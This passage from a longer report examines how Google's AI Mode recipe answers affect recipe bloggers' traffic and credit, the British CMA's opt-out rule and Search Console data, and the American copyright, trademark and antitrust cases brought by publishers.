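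Google has made several rounds of changes with the stated aim of helping people visit websites, so the number of visits is the obvious test of whether they worked. Google hasn't published that number, although it could easily have answered its critics by doing so if the cards had greatly increased clicks. This is weak evidence that the increase was small, since Google may have other reasons for withholding the data that it hasn't given.

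Comparing a site's traffic before and after 30 June wouldn't show whether the new cards had helped, because Google also changed the AI Overviews in August and September and the links in October, and people look for different food in December than in June. Comparing the same months in 2025 and 2026 avoids the seasonal problem, but Google's logging error makes click-through rates for late 2025 look too low. The rates could therefore appear to recover a year later even if the new cards had no effect.

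### An experiment that would measure the effect

A proper test would randomly show people making the same searches one of four versions of AI Mode's answer. The versions would have to vary separately whether the carousel appears and whether a full AI recipe or only a short overview appears below it. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate what could be learned from the results.

| Visits to recipe sites per 100 searches | With a full AI recipe | With a short overview only |
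|---|---|---|
| No carousel | 20 | 45 |
| Carousel at the top | 28 | 60 |

With these results, Google could truthfully say that the carousel had raised visits by 40%, from 20 to 28. But replacing the AI recipe with a short overview would have raised visits more, even without a carousel, so the Gallaghers would be right that the AI recipe was the main obstacle. If the real numbers in the right-hand column were only slightly higher than those in the left, their case for removing the AI recipe would depend on false credit and bad recipes rather than lost visits.

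Comparing searches with and without a carousel wouldn't be enough, because Google presumably shows carousels when it thinks people want recipes, and those people may be more likely to visit a recipe site anyway. The same caution applied to the position of AI Overviews in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

Their browser extension shows how outsiders could run the test. A similar extension could hide the carousel or cut off an AI recipe after the opening lines. Researchers studying recipes could send only recipe searches to AI Mode, which would give participants less reason to quit than if all their searches went there.

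An experiment on recipe results would have difficulty collecting enough searches. When they registered their experiment, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, estimated that they needed about 125 people per group to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks on searches with AI summaries. People in their control group who stayed for the full two weeks made about 98 searches each, and roughly 42% of searches in the experiment brought up an AI Overview, so 125 people would supply about 5,100 relevant searches. If each person made only two recipe searches in that time, they would supply 250. A recipe study would need many more people, a longer duration, or participants who cook often.

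They should also record branded and unbranded searches separately and, for branded ones, count how many visits went to the site the cook had named. Asking people afterwards whether they made the dish and how it turned out would give some evidence about bad recipes as well as lost visits.

This kind of extension works only on desktop computers, but most of Inspired Taste's visitors use phones. Google could run the same comparison on phones, using far more searches than any university could collect.

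## Opting out of Google's AI answers: the British rule and Google's control

Google decides whether to show recipe cards, carousels and full AI recipes, and can withdraw any of them. Since the summer of 2026, recipe sites have also been able to take their pages out of Google's AI answers while staying in the ordinary results. Google announced it was developing this option after the CMA, the British competition regulator, proposed in January 2026 to require one. The CMA imposed its publisher conduct requirement on 3 June, and most of it came into force on 3 December.

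### The older ways out

Site owners could already limit how Google used their pages, but none of the older controls could remove a recipe from AI answers without also affecting its ordinary search listing.

| Older control | Can the page still appear in AI answers? | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking snippets | No | The ordinary link loses its text preview |
| Google-Extended | Yes | It limits AI training and some uses outside Search |
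| Noindex | No | The page disappears from Google Search |

To appear in Google's AI answers, a page must be eligible for a snippet, the text that Google shows under a link. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* confirms that its older preview controls also apply to AI Overviews. A blogger could therefore keep her pages out of AI answers by blocking snippets, but her links would then have no description, unlike competing links.

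Google-Extended is easier to misunderstand, because a blogger who used it could reasonably think she had left AI Mode, when AI Mode can still retrieve her recipe. It also can't undo past training. The CMA expects Google to keep opted-out content out of further training of the models behind its search answers, but doesn't require Google to remove content those models have already been trained on.

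### What the British rule requires

The CMA could impose the rule because it had given Google "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025. This legal designation lets the CMA set rules for a dominant firm's conduct. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* defines a publisher as "any party that makes content available on the web", so a one-person recipe blog has the same rights under the rule as a newspaper.

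The rule covers publishers anywhere, but most of its duties apply only to AI answers shown to people in the United Kingdom. A blogger in Ohio has rights under the rule over how Google uses her recipe when a cook in Leeds asks AI Mode for a key lime pie, but not when a cook in Chicago does.

Google must let publishers withhold their content from being used to train its AI and from grounding, the step in which the system retrieves pages to write an answer. Publishers must be able to withdraw a whole directory, such as a site's dessert section, from grounding in search. From 3 March 2027, nine months after the CMA imposed the rule, they must also be able to withdraw single pages. Google argued that page-level control would require it to crawl pages constantly. The CMA saw no evidence of that and noted that Google already offers similarly detailed controls for other purposes.

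With page-level control, a blogger could withdraw only the recipe that AI Mode keeps getting wrong. She still couldn't opt out of AI Mode while staying in AI Overviews. Several publishers asked for that choice, but the CMA thought it could make the controls too complicated. Recipe sites have a good reason to want it, because in early 2026 Google was shortening AI Overviews on searches for Inspired Taste while AI Mode still gave full recipes under the site's name.

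Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that a site could block one and allow the other. The CMA judged this about as effective as an opt-out setting but less proportionate, and said someone would still have to check what Google did internally with the pages it collected.

Google must not punish sites for opting out. According to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, Google can't introduce ranking signals designed to push those sites down, or change how it displays their links in order to reduce clicks. Sites that opt out should keep their snippets. The CMA accepts that Google may not be able to prevent every indirect effect on ranking. Unlike the other duties, the ban on punishing sites isn't limited to answers shown in the UK, because publishers might fear that Google would downrank them elsewhere.

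The rule doesn't require Google to pay anyone. Some publishers asked the CMA to speed up work on fair terms, including payment, and the CMA said it would "if needed".

### Credit and corrections

Google must also take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately in AI answers, and give people a clear way to reach the source. It may weigh this against the user's experience, the look of the page and the variety of sources.

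This duty fits a copied recipe better than a falsely branded one. If AI Mode repeats Inspired Taste's chicken and dumplings recipe, Google should credit and link to Inspired Taste. If AI Mode puts the Inspired Taste name on another site's key lime pie recipe, the credit is inaccurate, but the content that lacks proper attribution belongs to the other site. The Gallaghers could argue that Google hadn't taken reasonable steps, but the wording doesn't directly address their complaint that their name is on a recipe they didn't write.

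Attribution is even harder when an answer merges several recipes. The CMA's proposed guidance referred to sources making a "significant contribution" to an answer. The CMA dropped the phrase after Google objected that this was difficult to determine and could force it to list dozens of irrelevant pages. The rule doesn't stop Google from merging recipes, and a bad merged recipe could comply if its citations were correct.

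The CMA also dropped a proposal to make Google disclose measures of factual accuracy, partly because only Google would have had to publish them. Google only has to explain how it ensures and measures accuracy and what it does about errors.

In December 2025 Adam Gallagher asked Google for an official channel for complaints. Some publishers asked the CMA to require something similar, but the CMA decided this would be too onerous because Google might have to handle complaints from a significant share of the billions of sites in its index. Google must instead tell publishers how they can flag inaccurate or missing credit. Google's answers already have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but publishers can't see what it does with the responses.

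Google has now published guidance on attribution and factuality. Its main guide for site owners links to this guidance and advises them to check their own pages for factual errors, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*. That advice is useful to bloggers whose recipes contain mistakes, but it wouldn't have helped the Gallaghers, whose page had the right recipe.

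### The setting in Search Console

The opt-out is in Search Console, under "Search generative AI" in Settings. Sites are included by default. If an owner excludes a site, its links and content are removed from AI answers, usually within a day or two, and the site gets no impressions or visits from them. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* lists AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, its feed of suggested articles, among the features covered. 9to5Google reported that the setting doesn't affect the Gemini app.

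Google's control applies to a "property", Search Console's term for a domain, subdomain or folder that an owner has registered. Each property inherits the setting of the larger one that contains it unless the owner overrides it. A blogger who keeps her desserts in one folder can exclude only those. If her site mixes recipes and articles at the same level, she may have to make one choice for all of them until the page-level control is available.

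Google began testing the setting on 3 June and started rolling it out worldwide on 31 August, according to *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (Schwartz, 2026). The British rule doesn't require Google to offer the setting outside the UK. American bloggers can opt out of answers shown to American cooks because Google allows it, and Google could presumably withdraw the option.

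The effect of opting out on the recipe carousels that Google now shows in AI Mode is less clear. Carousels are an older search feature, but these appear inside an AI answer. Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI search features means now* raised the same question about news carousels, which Google's help page didn't address. One analyst thought that a publisher that opted out would probably lose its place in those carousels. If recipe carousels work the same way, a site that opts out would also lose the cards that bloggers welcomed in June and December.

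### The new click data

Until December, Google's report on AI answers showed site owners impressions but not clicks, so they couldn't tell how many visits they would lose by opting out. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*).

The British rule requires Google to supply clicks and click-through rates from AI answers separately from those for ordinary results. On 1 December, two days before the deadline, Google began adding both to Search Console for sites around the world. The rule doesn't require Google to separate AI Mode from AI Overviews, and the new figures combine them. Bloggers therefore can't isolate the effect of the June cards, which appeared only in AI Mode.

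Google also announced query groups, which sort the searches in which a site appeared into topics. It won't show individual searches, citing privacy. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) described the groups as still to come. They will be most useful to recipe sites if they separate "inspired taste key lime pie" from "key lime pie", because opting out has different consequences for the two.

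Alongside the new data, Google reported that half of the sites that appear in AI answers every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative Al Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). In an early check of ten sites, the combined click-through rate from AI answers was less than half the rate from web search (Southern, 2026, *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*).

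Both figures can be true. Suppose a small site and a large site each have a click-through rate of 4% in Search overall. In AI answers, the small site gets 1,000 impressions at a rate of 6%, and the large site gets 100,000 at 1%. Half of the sites do better in AI answers, but the two sites together get 1,060 clicks from 101,000 impressions, a rate of about 1%. Ten sites are too few to represent the web, and neither figure is specific to recipes.

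In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) compared two periods on several sites and found that AI impressions in Search rose on all of them, while click-through rates fell on most. He warned that his sites weren't a fair sample and that the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced. If a cook reads a full AI recipe and closes the page, the site may record an impression, but its owner can't tell whether the cook would otherwise have visited.

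The CMA also expects Google to let sites identify visits from AI answers in their own records. A blogger could then check how long those visitors stay and how much advertising income they bring, without relying on Google's description of the clicks as higher quality.

### What a recipe site gives up

Suppose a recipe site gets 10,000 clicks a month from Google, 9,000 from ordinary results and 1,000 from links in AI answers. If it opts out, it loses the 1,000, and its ordinary clicks would have to rise by about 11% to make up for them.

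When a site opts out of Google's AI answers, someone who would have tapped its link in an AI Overview might still find it in the ordinary results below. AI Mode has no ordinary results list, so the site doesn't appear there.

An 11% rise seems unlikely for a search such as "lemon chicken thighs". Thousands of other sites have a recipe, and AI Mode can write one from theirs. Google's help page *Search generative AI control* warns that content from other sites will remain and "may appear similar to yours". A cook who was satisfied with the AI recipe before the site opted out will probably still be satisfied afterwards.

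In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, a browser extension removed the whole AI Overview, whereas an opt-out removes one site from it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that opting out would bring clicks back. It is a better guide to what would happen if Google stopped showing the Overview, or if so many sites opted out that Google had nothing good to put in it.

Opting out makes more sense for a dish that is hard to find elsewhere. If a blogger invented it and nobody has copied it, Google may have too little material for a full recipe, and readers would have to follow the ordinary link to get one. A site that gets few clicks from AI answers also loses less by opting out. If only 100 of the 10,000 clicks came from them, a 1% rise in ordinary clicks would make up the loss. Some bloggers might accept a small loss to keep their photos and instructions out of untested recipes.

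Google told the CMA that the threat of losing publishers gives it every incentive to fix systematic errors. This argument is more convincing for a large newspaper with exclusive reporting than for one of many sites with a lemon chicken recipe. The CMA expects the opt-out to put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals", but gives news organisations as its example. Recipe sites would have more influence if many left together, but when one leaves early, the sites that stay get the links it would have had.

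Abu-Fadel reported that David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers concerned with AI standards, thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic to keep them from opting out. The recipe carousels would fit that strategy, since the more clicks they bring, the more a site loses by opting out. They also fit Google's explanation that it is trying to help people find recipe creators.

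Opting out will also hurt publishers more if AI answers take over more of Google. Some publishers told the CMA that opting out could eventually amount to leaving search altogether, according to the CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary*. The CMA answered that traditional search was still an important source of traffic. That is a fair answer while AI Mode handles about 7% of searches, but it will be weaker if Google continues to merge AI Mode with the ordinary results page.

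Once the page-level control is available, a recipe blogger could test the effect of opting out on her own site. If she had 200 similar recipes, she could choose 100 at random, opt those out for two months, and compare total clicks from Google across the two groups. Random selection would stop her from withdrawing only the recipes that were already doing badly. Running the test between January and March would be safer than running it in the weeks before Christmas, when a mistake would cost the most. The test would measure the effect of opting out while other sites stay in, which is the choice she faces.

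### Searches that name the site

The case for opting out looks stronger for branded queries. A cook who types "inspired taste key lime pie" wants that site's recipe, and the site would gain if Google could no longer offer a recipe in place of the site's.

Suppose 2,000 of the hypothetical site's 9,000 ordinary clicks come from branded queries. Those 2,000 would have to rise by 50% to replace the 1,000 lost clicks. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding AI Overviews raised clicks by about 60% on the searches that had them. The site would therefore gain about 1,200 clicks, slightly more than it lost, if every branded query had an Overview, the opt-out removed it, and the average effect applied. The last condition is doubtful, because the experiment found no clear effect for people looking for a particular site. But few of those searches can have produced a full recipe under the site's own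 name, and such a recipe may deter more clicks than an ordinary summary does.

Opting out may not remove the AI recipe. It stops Google from using content crawled from the site, but Google doesn't say that its AI will stop mentioning the site's name. Other websites copy and describe recipes and name the people who wrote them. If AI Mode can find a copy of the Gallaghers' pie recipe elsewhere, the published description of the setting doesn't rule out AI Mode presenting that version as Inspired Taste's.

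In March the couple said that AI Mode's answers already cited only other sites. Opting out could hardly improve those answers. If an answer does link correctly to their site, opting out might make it worse by removing the link but leaving the name. The setting should remove photos that Google takes from their site, but it probably doesn't affect copies on other sites or videos on YouTube.

The British rule doesn't clearly stop Google from using copies of withheld content that it finds on other sites. Google must not try to get around an opt-out by acquiring the content from other sources, and the CMA's example is knowingly paying a third party to crawl the site. Finding a copy through ordinary crawling is different, since Google would be collecting it from another publisher that hasn't opted out. The CMA also lets Google use open-source datasets whose content was obtained legally, even if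 they include pages from a site that has opted out.

A blogger could argue that an answer that puts her name on a copied recipe breaks the attribution duty, whether or not she has opted out. But the CMA declined to require a complaints process, so she can't use one to force Google to correct the answer. To stop the copying, she would have to pursue the sites that copied her.

A site owner can test the effect most easily by opting out one folder and running the same branded searches before and after. The owner would need to run each search many times, because AI Mode's answers vary even without the opt-out. If AI Mode still gives a full recipe under the site's name, the owner can reverse the choice.

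### The European Commission's investigation

On 9 December 2025, the Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of online content for AI. The investigation was still pending in June 2026, when the CMA named it as an example of the foreign developments it would consider when reviewing its own rule.

An open investigation doesn't oblige Google to change anything. A recipe site in France or Germany can opt out of AI answers shown to local cooks because Google extended its setting worldwide. If the Commission found that Google had broken EU competition law, it could fine the company and order it to end the conduct throughout the EU. That could replace a setting Google can remove with a right that European sites can enforce. The Commission could also address payment, which the CMA has so far left out.

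## What American copyright and competition law offers recipe writers

The United States has no rule like the British one, so an American blogger who wants to force Google to change its AI answers has to sue. The obvious ground is copyright, but it offers less protection than many bloggers might expect because it doesn't cover a recipe's list of ingredients or the underlying cooking method.

### What copyright protects on a recipe page

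Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts and methods free for anyone to use. The US Copyright Office says in its circular *Works Not Protected by Copyright* that it can't register a mere list of ingredients or a simple set of directions. A registration can cover the written explanation and photographs that accompany a recipe, but not the dish.

| Part of the page | Copyright protection |
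|---|---|
| Ingredients and quantities | None |
| Bare steps, temperatures and times | None |
| Introduction, stories and explanations | Yes, for the original wording |
| Photographs and video | Yes |
| Name of the site | None, though trademark law may protect it |

The leading case is Publications International v. Meredith, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 1996. Meredith had published a book of recipes made with Dannon yogurt and accused a rival of copying many of them. The court overturned an order against the rival. It treated each ingredient list as a statement of facts and the directions as a procedure, which the Copyright Act does not protect. It left open the possibility of protection for cookbook authors who mix their directions with reminiscences or suggest wine and music to go with the meal.

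Copyright leaves much of a recipe blogger's work unprotected. A blogger may bake a cake eleven times before settling on 180 grams of sugar, then spend ten minutes writing about her grandmother's kitchen. Copyright covers the story but not the amount of sugar. Her testing doesn't change this, because the Supreme Court held in Feist v. Rural Telephone (1991), a case about a phone directory, that hard work alone doesn't make something copyrightable.

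### Merged recipes, close copies and reused photos

Merged recipes are the hardest to challenge. If AI Mode takes the milk from one page and the juice from another, it has taken two facts. If it also writes the steps in new words, it has probably copied nothing that copyright protects, even if the resulting recipe is bad. The owner of a recipe collection can have some protection for how she chose and arranged the recipes, but an answer that draws on one recipe from each of ten sites doesn't reproduce anyone's arrangement.

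Near-verbatim text makes a better case, depending on which words Google repeats. The Gallaghers' chicken and dumplings recipe is a borderline example. The matching amounts and cooking times that PiunikaWeb described are facts, but the tips about dropping the dumplings from a spoon could be protected if the AI copied distinctive phrasing. However, courts don't protect wording that is largely dictated by the idea, and there are few ways to tell someone to use a spoon. Copying several paragraphs of an introduction would be much stronger evidence of infringement.

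Google could still argue fair use, a defense that allows some uses of protected work without permission. Courts consider, among other things, why the defendant used the work and whether the use harms the market for it. A blogger would have a good argument that the market is harmed, since a cook who has Google's copy doesn't need to open the blogger's page.

AI companies won two fair use disputes in June 2025. The journalism magazine CJR (2025) reported that one judge found Anthropic hadn't broken the law by training its Claude chatbot on copyrighted books, and that another threw out a suit by authors against Meta. Because both cases were about training, they are a weak guide to a case about text that AI Mode displays. The judge in the Anthropic case noted that the authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books.

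The bloggers' best copyright claim is probably over their photographs. A picture of a finished pie is protected even though the recipe isn't, and the Gallaghers complained that Google showed their pictures beside recipes they hadn't written. But Google could cite Perfect 10 v. Amazon (2007), in which a federal appeals court in California held that Google's thumbnail images were probably fair use, partly because they directed people to the pages where the pictures came from.

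That reasoning suits a recipe card, which links to the photographer's site. It is less convincing for a photo beside a synthesized recipe, because the photo shows a dish that the instructions won't produce. Google could also argue that site owners consented by supplying photos in their markup and leaving image previews on. The opt-out it now offers would strengthen that argument. For videos on YouTube, which Google owns, it could cite the broad license that uploaders grant.

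Before suing, an American blogger has to register the work with the Copyright Office. If she registers early enough, normally before the copying begins, she can ask for $750 to $30,000 per work without proving what she lost, or up to $150,000 if the copying was willful. Otherwise, she has to prove her losses or Google's profits from the copying, which would be difficult for one photo in an answer that changes from search to search. The Copyright Office also has a small-claims board that can award up to $30,000, but a defendant can refuse to take part.

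### A site's name on a recipe it didn't write

The Gallaghers objected that the key lime pie recipe AI Mode labeled as theirs wasn't their recipe. Their copyright claim would be weaker if AI Mode had taken less from their page, but the label would be just as false.

The relevant law is section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. It prohibits using a name in commerce in a way that is likely to confuse people about who produced, sponsored or approved a product or service. A recipe site would have to show that:

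- readers recognize its name as a brand;
- Google used the name in commerce, in connection with a product or service;
- people were likely to be misled.

The site wouldn't need a registered trademark, and it wouldn't have to prove that Google copied anything or meant to deceive anyone.

The wording of the AI answer would matter a lot. "Based on recipes from Inspired Taste and nine other sites" could be true of a merged recipe, but "Our recipe below", a phrase the Gallaghers reported in June, presents it as Inspired Taste's own. A federal appeals court in New York made a similar distinction in King v. Innovation Books (1992), about a film marketed as *Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man* that King had no part in making. The court barred the credit that presented the film as his but allowed one saying it was based on his story.

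The same court had earlier sided with the comedy group Monty Python in Gilliam v. ABC (1976), after ABC cut 24 minutes from 90 minutes of the group's programs and broadcast the rest under the group's name. The Gallaghers describe something similar, saying that Google changes a recipe and keeps the name.

Google could point out in its defense that anyone may use a brand's name to refer to that brand, and that AI Mode couldn't credit Inspired Taste properly without naming it. The Supreme Court also narrowed trademark law in Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox (2003), holding that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced them, not whoever thought of the ideas in them. This makes it very hard for a blogger to use trademark law to demand credit when her recipe is copied without her name. Dastar is a weaker defense when Google names someone who didn't write the recipe, though the ruling's reach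 is still uncertain.

In the closest AI case, a group of publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in New York in February 2025, partly for allegedly inventing articles and attributing them to the publishers. The group includes Condé Nast, which owns the recipe site Epicurious. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the trademark claims, without deciding whether they were valid. The examples were articles rather than recipes, but the ruling suggests that a recipe site could get a false-attribution claim past a motion to dismiss.

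No recipe site appears to have sued Google on this ground. Cost is one likely reason, since a small site would have to gather evidence that readers were confused and pay lawyers for years. Site owners may also be afraid to sue. Jim Delmage of Sip and Feast said many people were scared even to talk about the problem because their livelihoods were involved, according to a Guardian article excerpted in beSpacific's *Google AI summaries are ruining the livelihoods of recipe writers*.

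Winning would also solve only part of the problem. A court could order Google to remove the Inspired Taste name from the pie recipe, but cooks could still get the same bad recipe without the name, and they would have no more reason than before to visit a recipe site.

### The competition cases

Competition law looked like a way to address lost visits directly. A publisher with a competition claim doesn't have to prove that Google copied protected wording, which especially helps recipe publishers. Two large companies brought such claims in 2025, though neither is a recipe site.

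Chegg, an online education company, accused Google of using its search monopoly to coerce publishers into supplying content for AI answers that compete with them, the legal news service MLex reported in *Chegg's litigation over alleged forcing of publishers to provide content* (2025). Chegg argued that in a competitive market it could refuse to supply content and rely on other search engines, but that it had "no meaningful alternative" to Google (MLex, 2025). Google answered that Chegg was neither its customer nor its competitor in search, and couldn't build a case on a shrinking "costless benefit" (MLex, 2025).

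Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google in September 2025. It said AI Overviews appeared on about 20% of the searches that linked to its sites, according to Search Engine Land's *Penske Media sues Google, says AI Overviews hurt revenue, traffic*. It also pointed out that OpenAI, which has no comparable search monopoly, pays major publishers for content. By the end of 2024, Penske's income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak, Tobitt (2026) reported in *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google*. The company said it couldn't leave Google search because losing its place there would be "devastating".

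Both companies relied on a theory called coercive reciprocal dealing. Suppose the only supermarket in a town will stock a baker's bread only if he gives its café free cakes. He agrees because he has nowhere else to sell the bread. Penske argued that Google was like the supermarket. Publishers had long let Google copy their pages in return for visits, which Moran calls an exchange of traffic for access in *"New Discoveries" at too High a Cost*. Google then used the same pages for AI answers without giving publishers anything more in return, and they couldn't refuse without losing the visits.

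Penske made five other claims, which its *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2026) lists as monopoly maintenance, tying, monopoly leveraging, attempted monopolization and unjust enrichment.

Search Engine Roundtable reported in December 2025 that at least one lawsuit against Google mentions the recipe problem, but it didn't name the case. Based only on the dates, Penske's is the most likely of the publishers' competition suits, because the company amended its complaint between September 2025 and February 2026. Chegg had amended its complaint by August 2025, before the recipe dispute reached the national press. A mention in another company's lawsuit wouldn't give recipe sites any right to compensation.

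### Judge Mehta's two rulings

The cases went to Amit Mehta, the federal judge in Washington who had ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. He first dismissed a similar case on 20 March 2026. Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, which own local newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi, had sued Google on behalf of a proposed class of publishers. Mehta found that they had no legal right to bring the claim (standing) and hadn't plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026).

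The newspapers had also accused Google of tying, which means forcing a buyer of one product to take another. Mehta said the arrangement was better described as selling one product on condition that the buyer supply a different one, Press Gazette reported. He also agreed with Google that Search and AI Overviews weren't the two separate products that a tying claim requires.

His description of the arrangement sounded a lot like reciprocal dealing, which gave Chegg and Penske some reason for hope. Daryl Lim, a law professor, called the ruling a setback for Penske but not a decisive defeat, according to Penn State Dickinson Law's *Associate Dean Daryl Lim comments on Google AI antitrust litigation*. In May the two companies asked for a hearing, arguing that their cases differed from the newspapers' "in outcome-determinative ways", according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on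 Google's motions to dismiss* (2026).

Mehta dismissed both on 30 September 2026. Google had mocked the idea of "some unspoken, unwritten 'bargain'" in a filing summarized in MLex's *Google files reply supporting dismissal of Penske Media's US antitrust claims* (2026), and Mehta agreed that there was no bargain. The publishers hadn't alleged any negotiated terms, commitments or messages showing that both sides had agreed to an exchange, according to Schwartz's *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* (2026). They only expected Google to send visitors if they made their content free. Mehta wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement" and that "[i]t is simply how a general search engine works", as quoted in Bryant's *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (2026).

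Recipe bloggers would face the same problem, since Google never promised them visits in return for free recipes. Google's guide to recipe markup is the closest thing to written terms, and it doesn't guarantee that search results will show even a photo or a star rating.

The ruling interprets "agreement" sensibly, but the result is awkward because a company that dominates search has little need to negotiate with the sites it copies. Its dominance therefore helps explain why those sites have no agreement to point to. The British regulator could avoid this problem because it could impose rules on a dominant firm without finding that the firm had broken an agreement.

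Mehta wrote that the court wasn't "unsympathetic" to publishers and referred to "other online creators whose content Google takes and repurposes without compensation", a description that fits recipe bloggers. But *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that he suggested the problem might be better suited to Congress or regulators than to antitrust law. Jason Kint, who heads a trade group for online publishers, replied that someone with authority had to act at some point, Schwartz reported.

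### What remains of the competition route

Neither Chegg nor Penske appears to have announced an appeal or a new complaint since the ruling. After the March decision, one of the newspaper publishers said his group might appeal, according to the Courier-Herald's *Publishers lose Google case, for now*. He runs three papers with two part-time staff and some freelancers, and has two other jobs. His situation suggests how hard it would be for a recipe blogger to sustain a case like this.

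Any new lawsuit would also depend on the government's case against Google. Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If the appeals court overturned the finding that Google has an illegal monopoly, publishers would lose their best evidence of its power.

Google's opt-out creates another difficulty for recipe sites that want to sue. Penske sued when it couldn't leave AI Overviews without damaging its place in ordinary search. A recipe site suing over Google's conduct today would have to explain why it didn't opt out. It could answer that opting out doesn't bring back visits if Google uses other sites' recipes instead, but that is harder to present as coercion than the choice Penske faced.

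Some publishers may get paid without winning in court. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) cites reporting that Google has begun a pilot that pays about 100 publishers for contributions to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. A recipe blogger would have little leverage in such a deal, because Google doesn't need a copyright license to use her ingredient quantities and oven times.

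### Whether recipes should have more protection

One argument for stronger protection is that bloggers pay for ingredients and spend days finding quantities that work, but anyone can then use the result for free. Advertising made this tolerable as long as cooks had to visit the site. Copycats had to find their own readers, but Google can show a reworded recipe to people already searching for that dish. If bloggers can't recover their costs, fewer will test recipes, and eventually the AI will have fewer good ones to draw on.

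According to beSpacific, Matt Rodbard, editor of the food site Taste, was pessimistic about sites that depend on advertising. Taste now publishes recipes less often and concentrates on journalism and a podcast, which have stronger copyright protection than a list of ingredients.

However, cooks have always adapted one another's dishes. The key lime pies on Inspired Taste, Sally's Baking Addiction and SugarHero all combine condensed milk, egg yolks and lime juice. If the first person to publish that combination had owned it, all three sites might have needed permission. A narrower right would raise the question of how different a recipe must be, and any cutoff, such as one more egg yolk, would seem arbitrary. Large food companies could afford to argue about this in court, and they would often be suing bloggers.

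Cooks also discourage copying through social norms. In a 2008 study of French chefs, Emmanuelle Fauchart and Eric von Hippel found that the chefs expected colleagues not to copy a recipe exactly and to credit its creator, and thought less of those who broke these rules. Such norms work because chefs care what other chefs think of them. An AI system has no reputation among cooks to protect, though Google's executives may dislike public criticism, as the Gallaghers assumed in their "polite shaming."

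Stronger copyright could also make AI recipes worse. If copying one tested recipe became legally risky, an AI company could protect itself by mixing several until nobody could recognize the originals, and cooks would be worse off than with an accurate copy. Current law already gives companies a slight incentive to do this, since repeating a blogger's wording carries more legal risk than blending her quantities with someone else's.

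Congress could avoid most of these problems by regulating AI services rather than changing who owns recipes. For example, it could prohibit a search company from putting a site's name on a recipe that the site didn't publish, or require payment when a full AI recipe draws on a site's work. The payment rule would be harder to write, because someone would have to decide how much each source contributed to a recipe. Under either rule, home cooks could still copy and adapt recipes.
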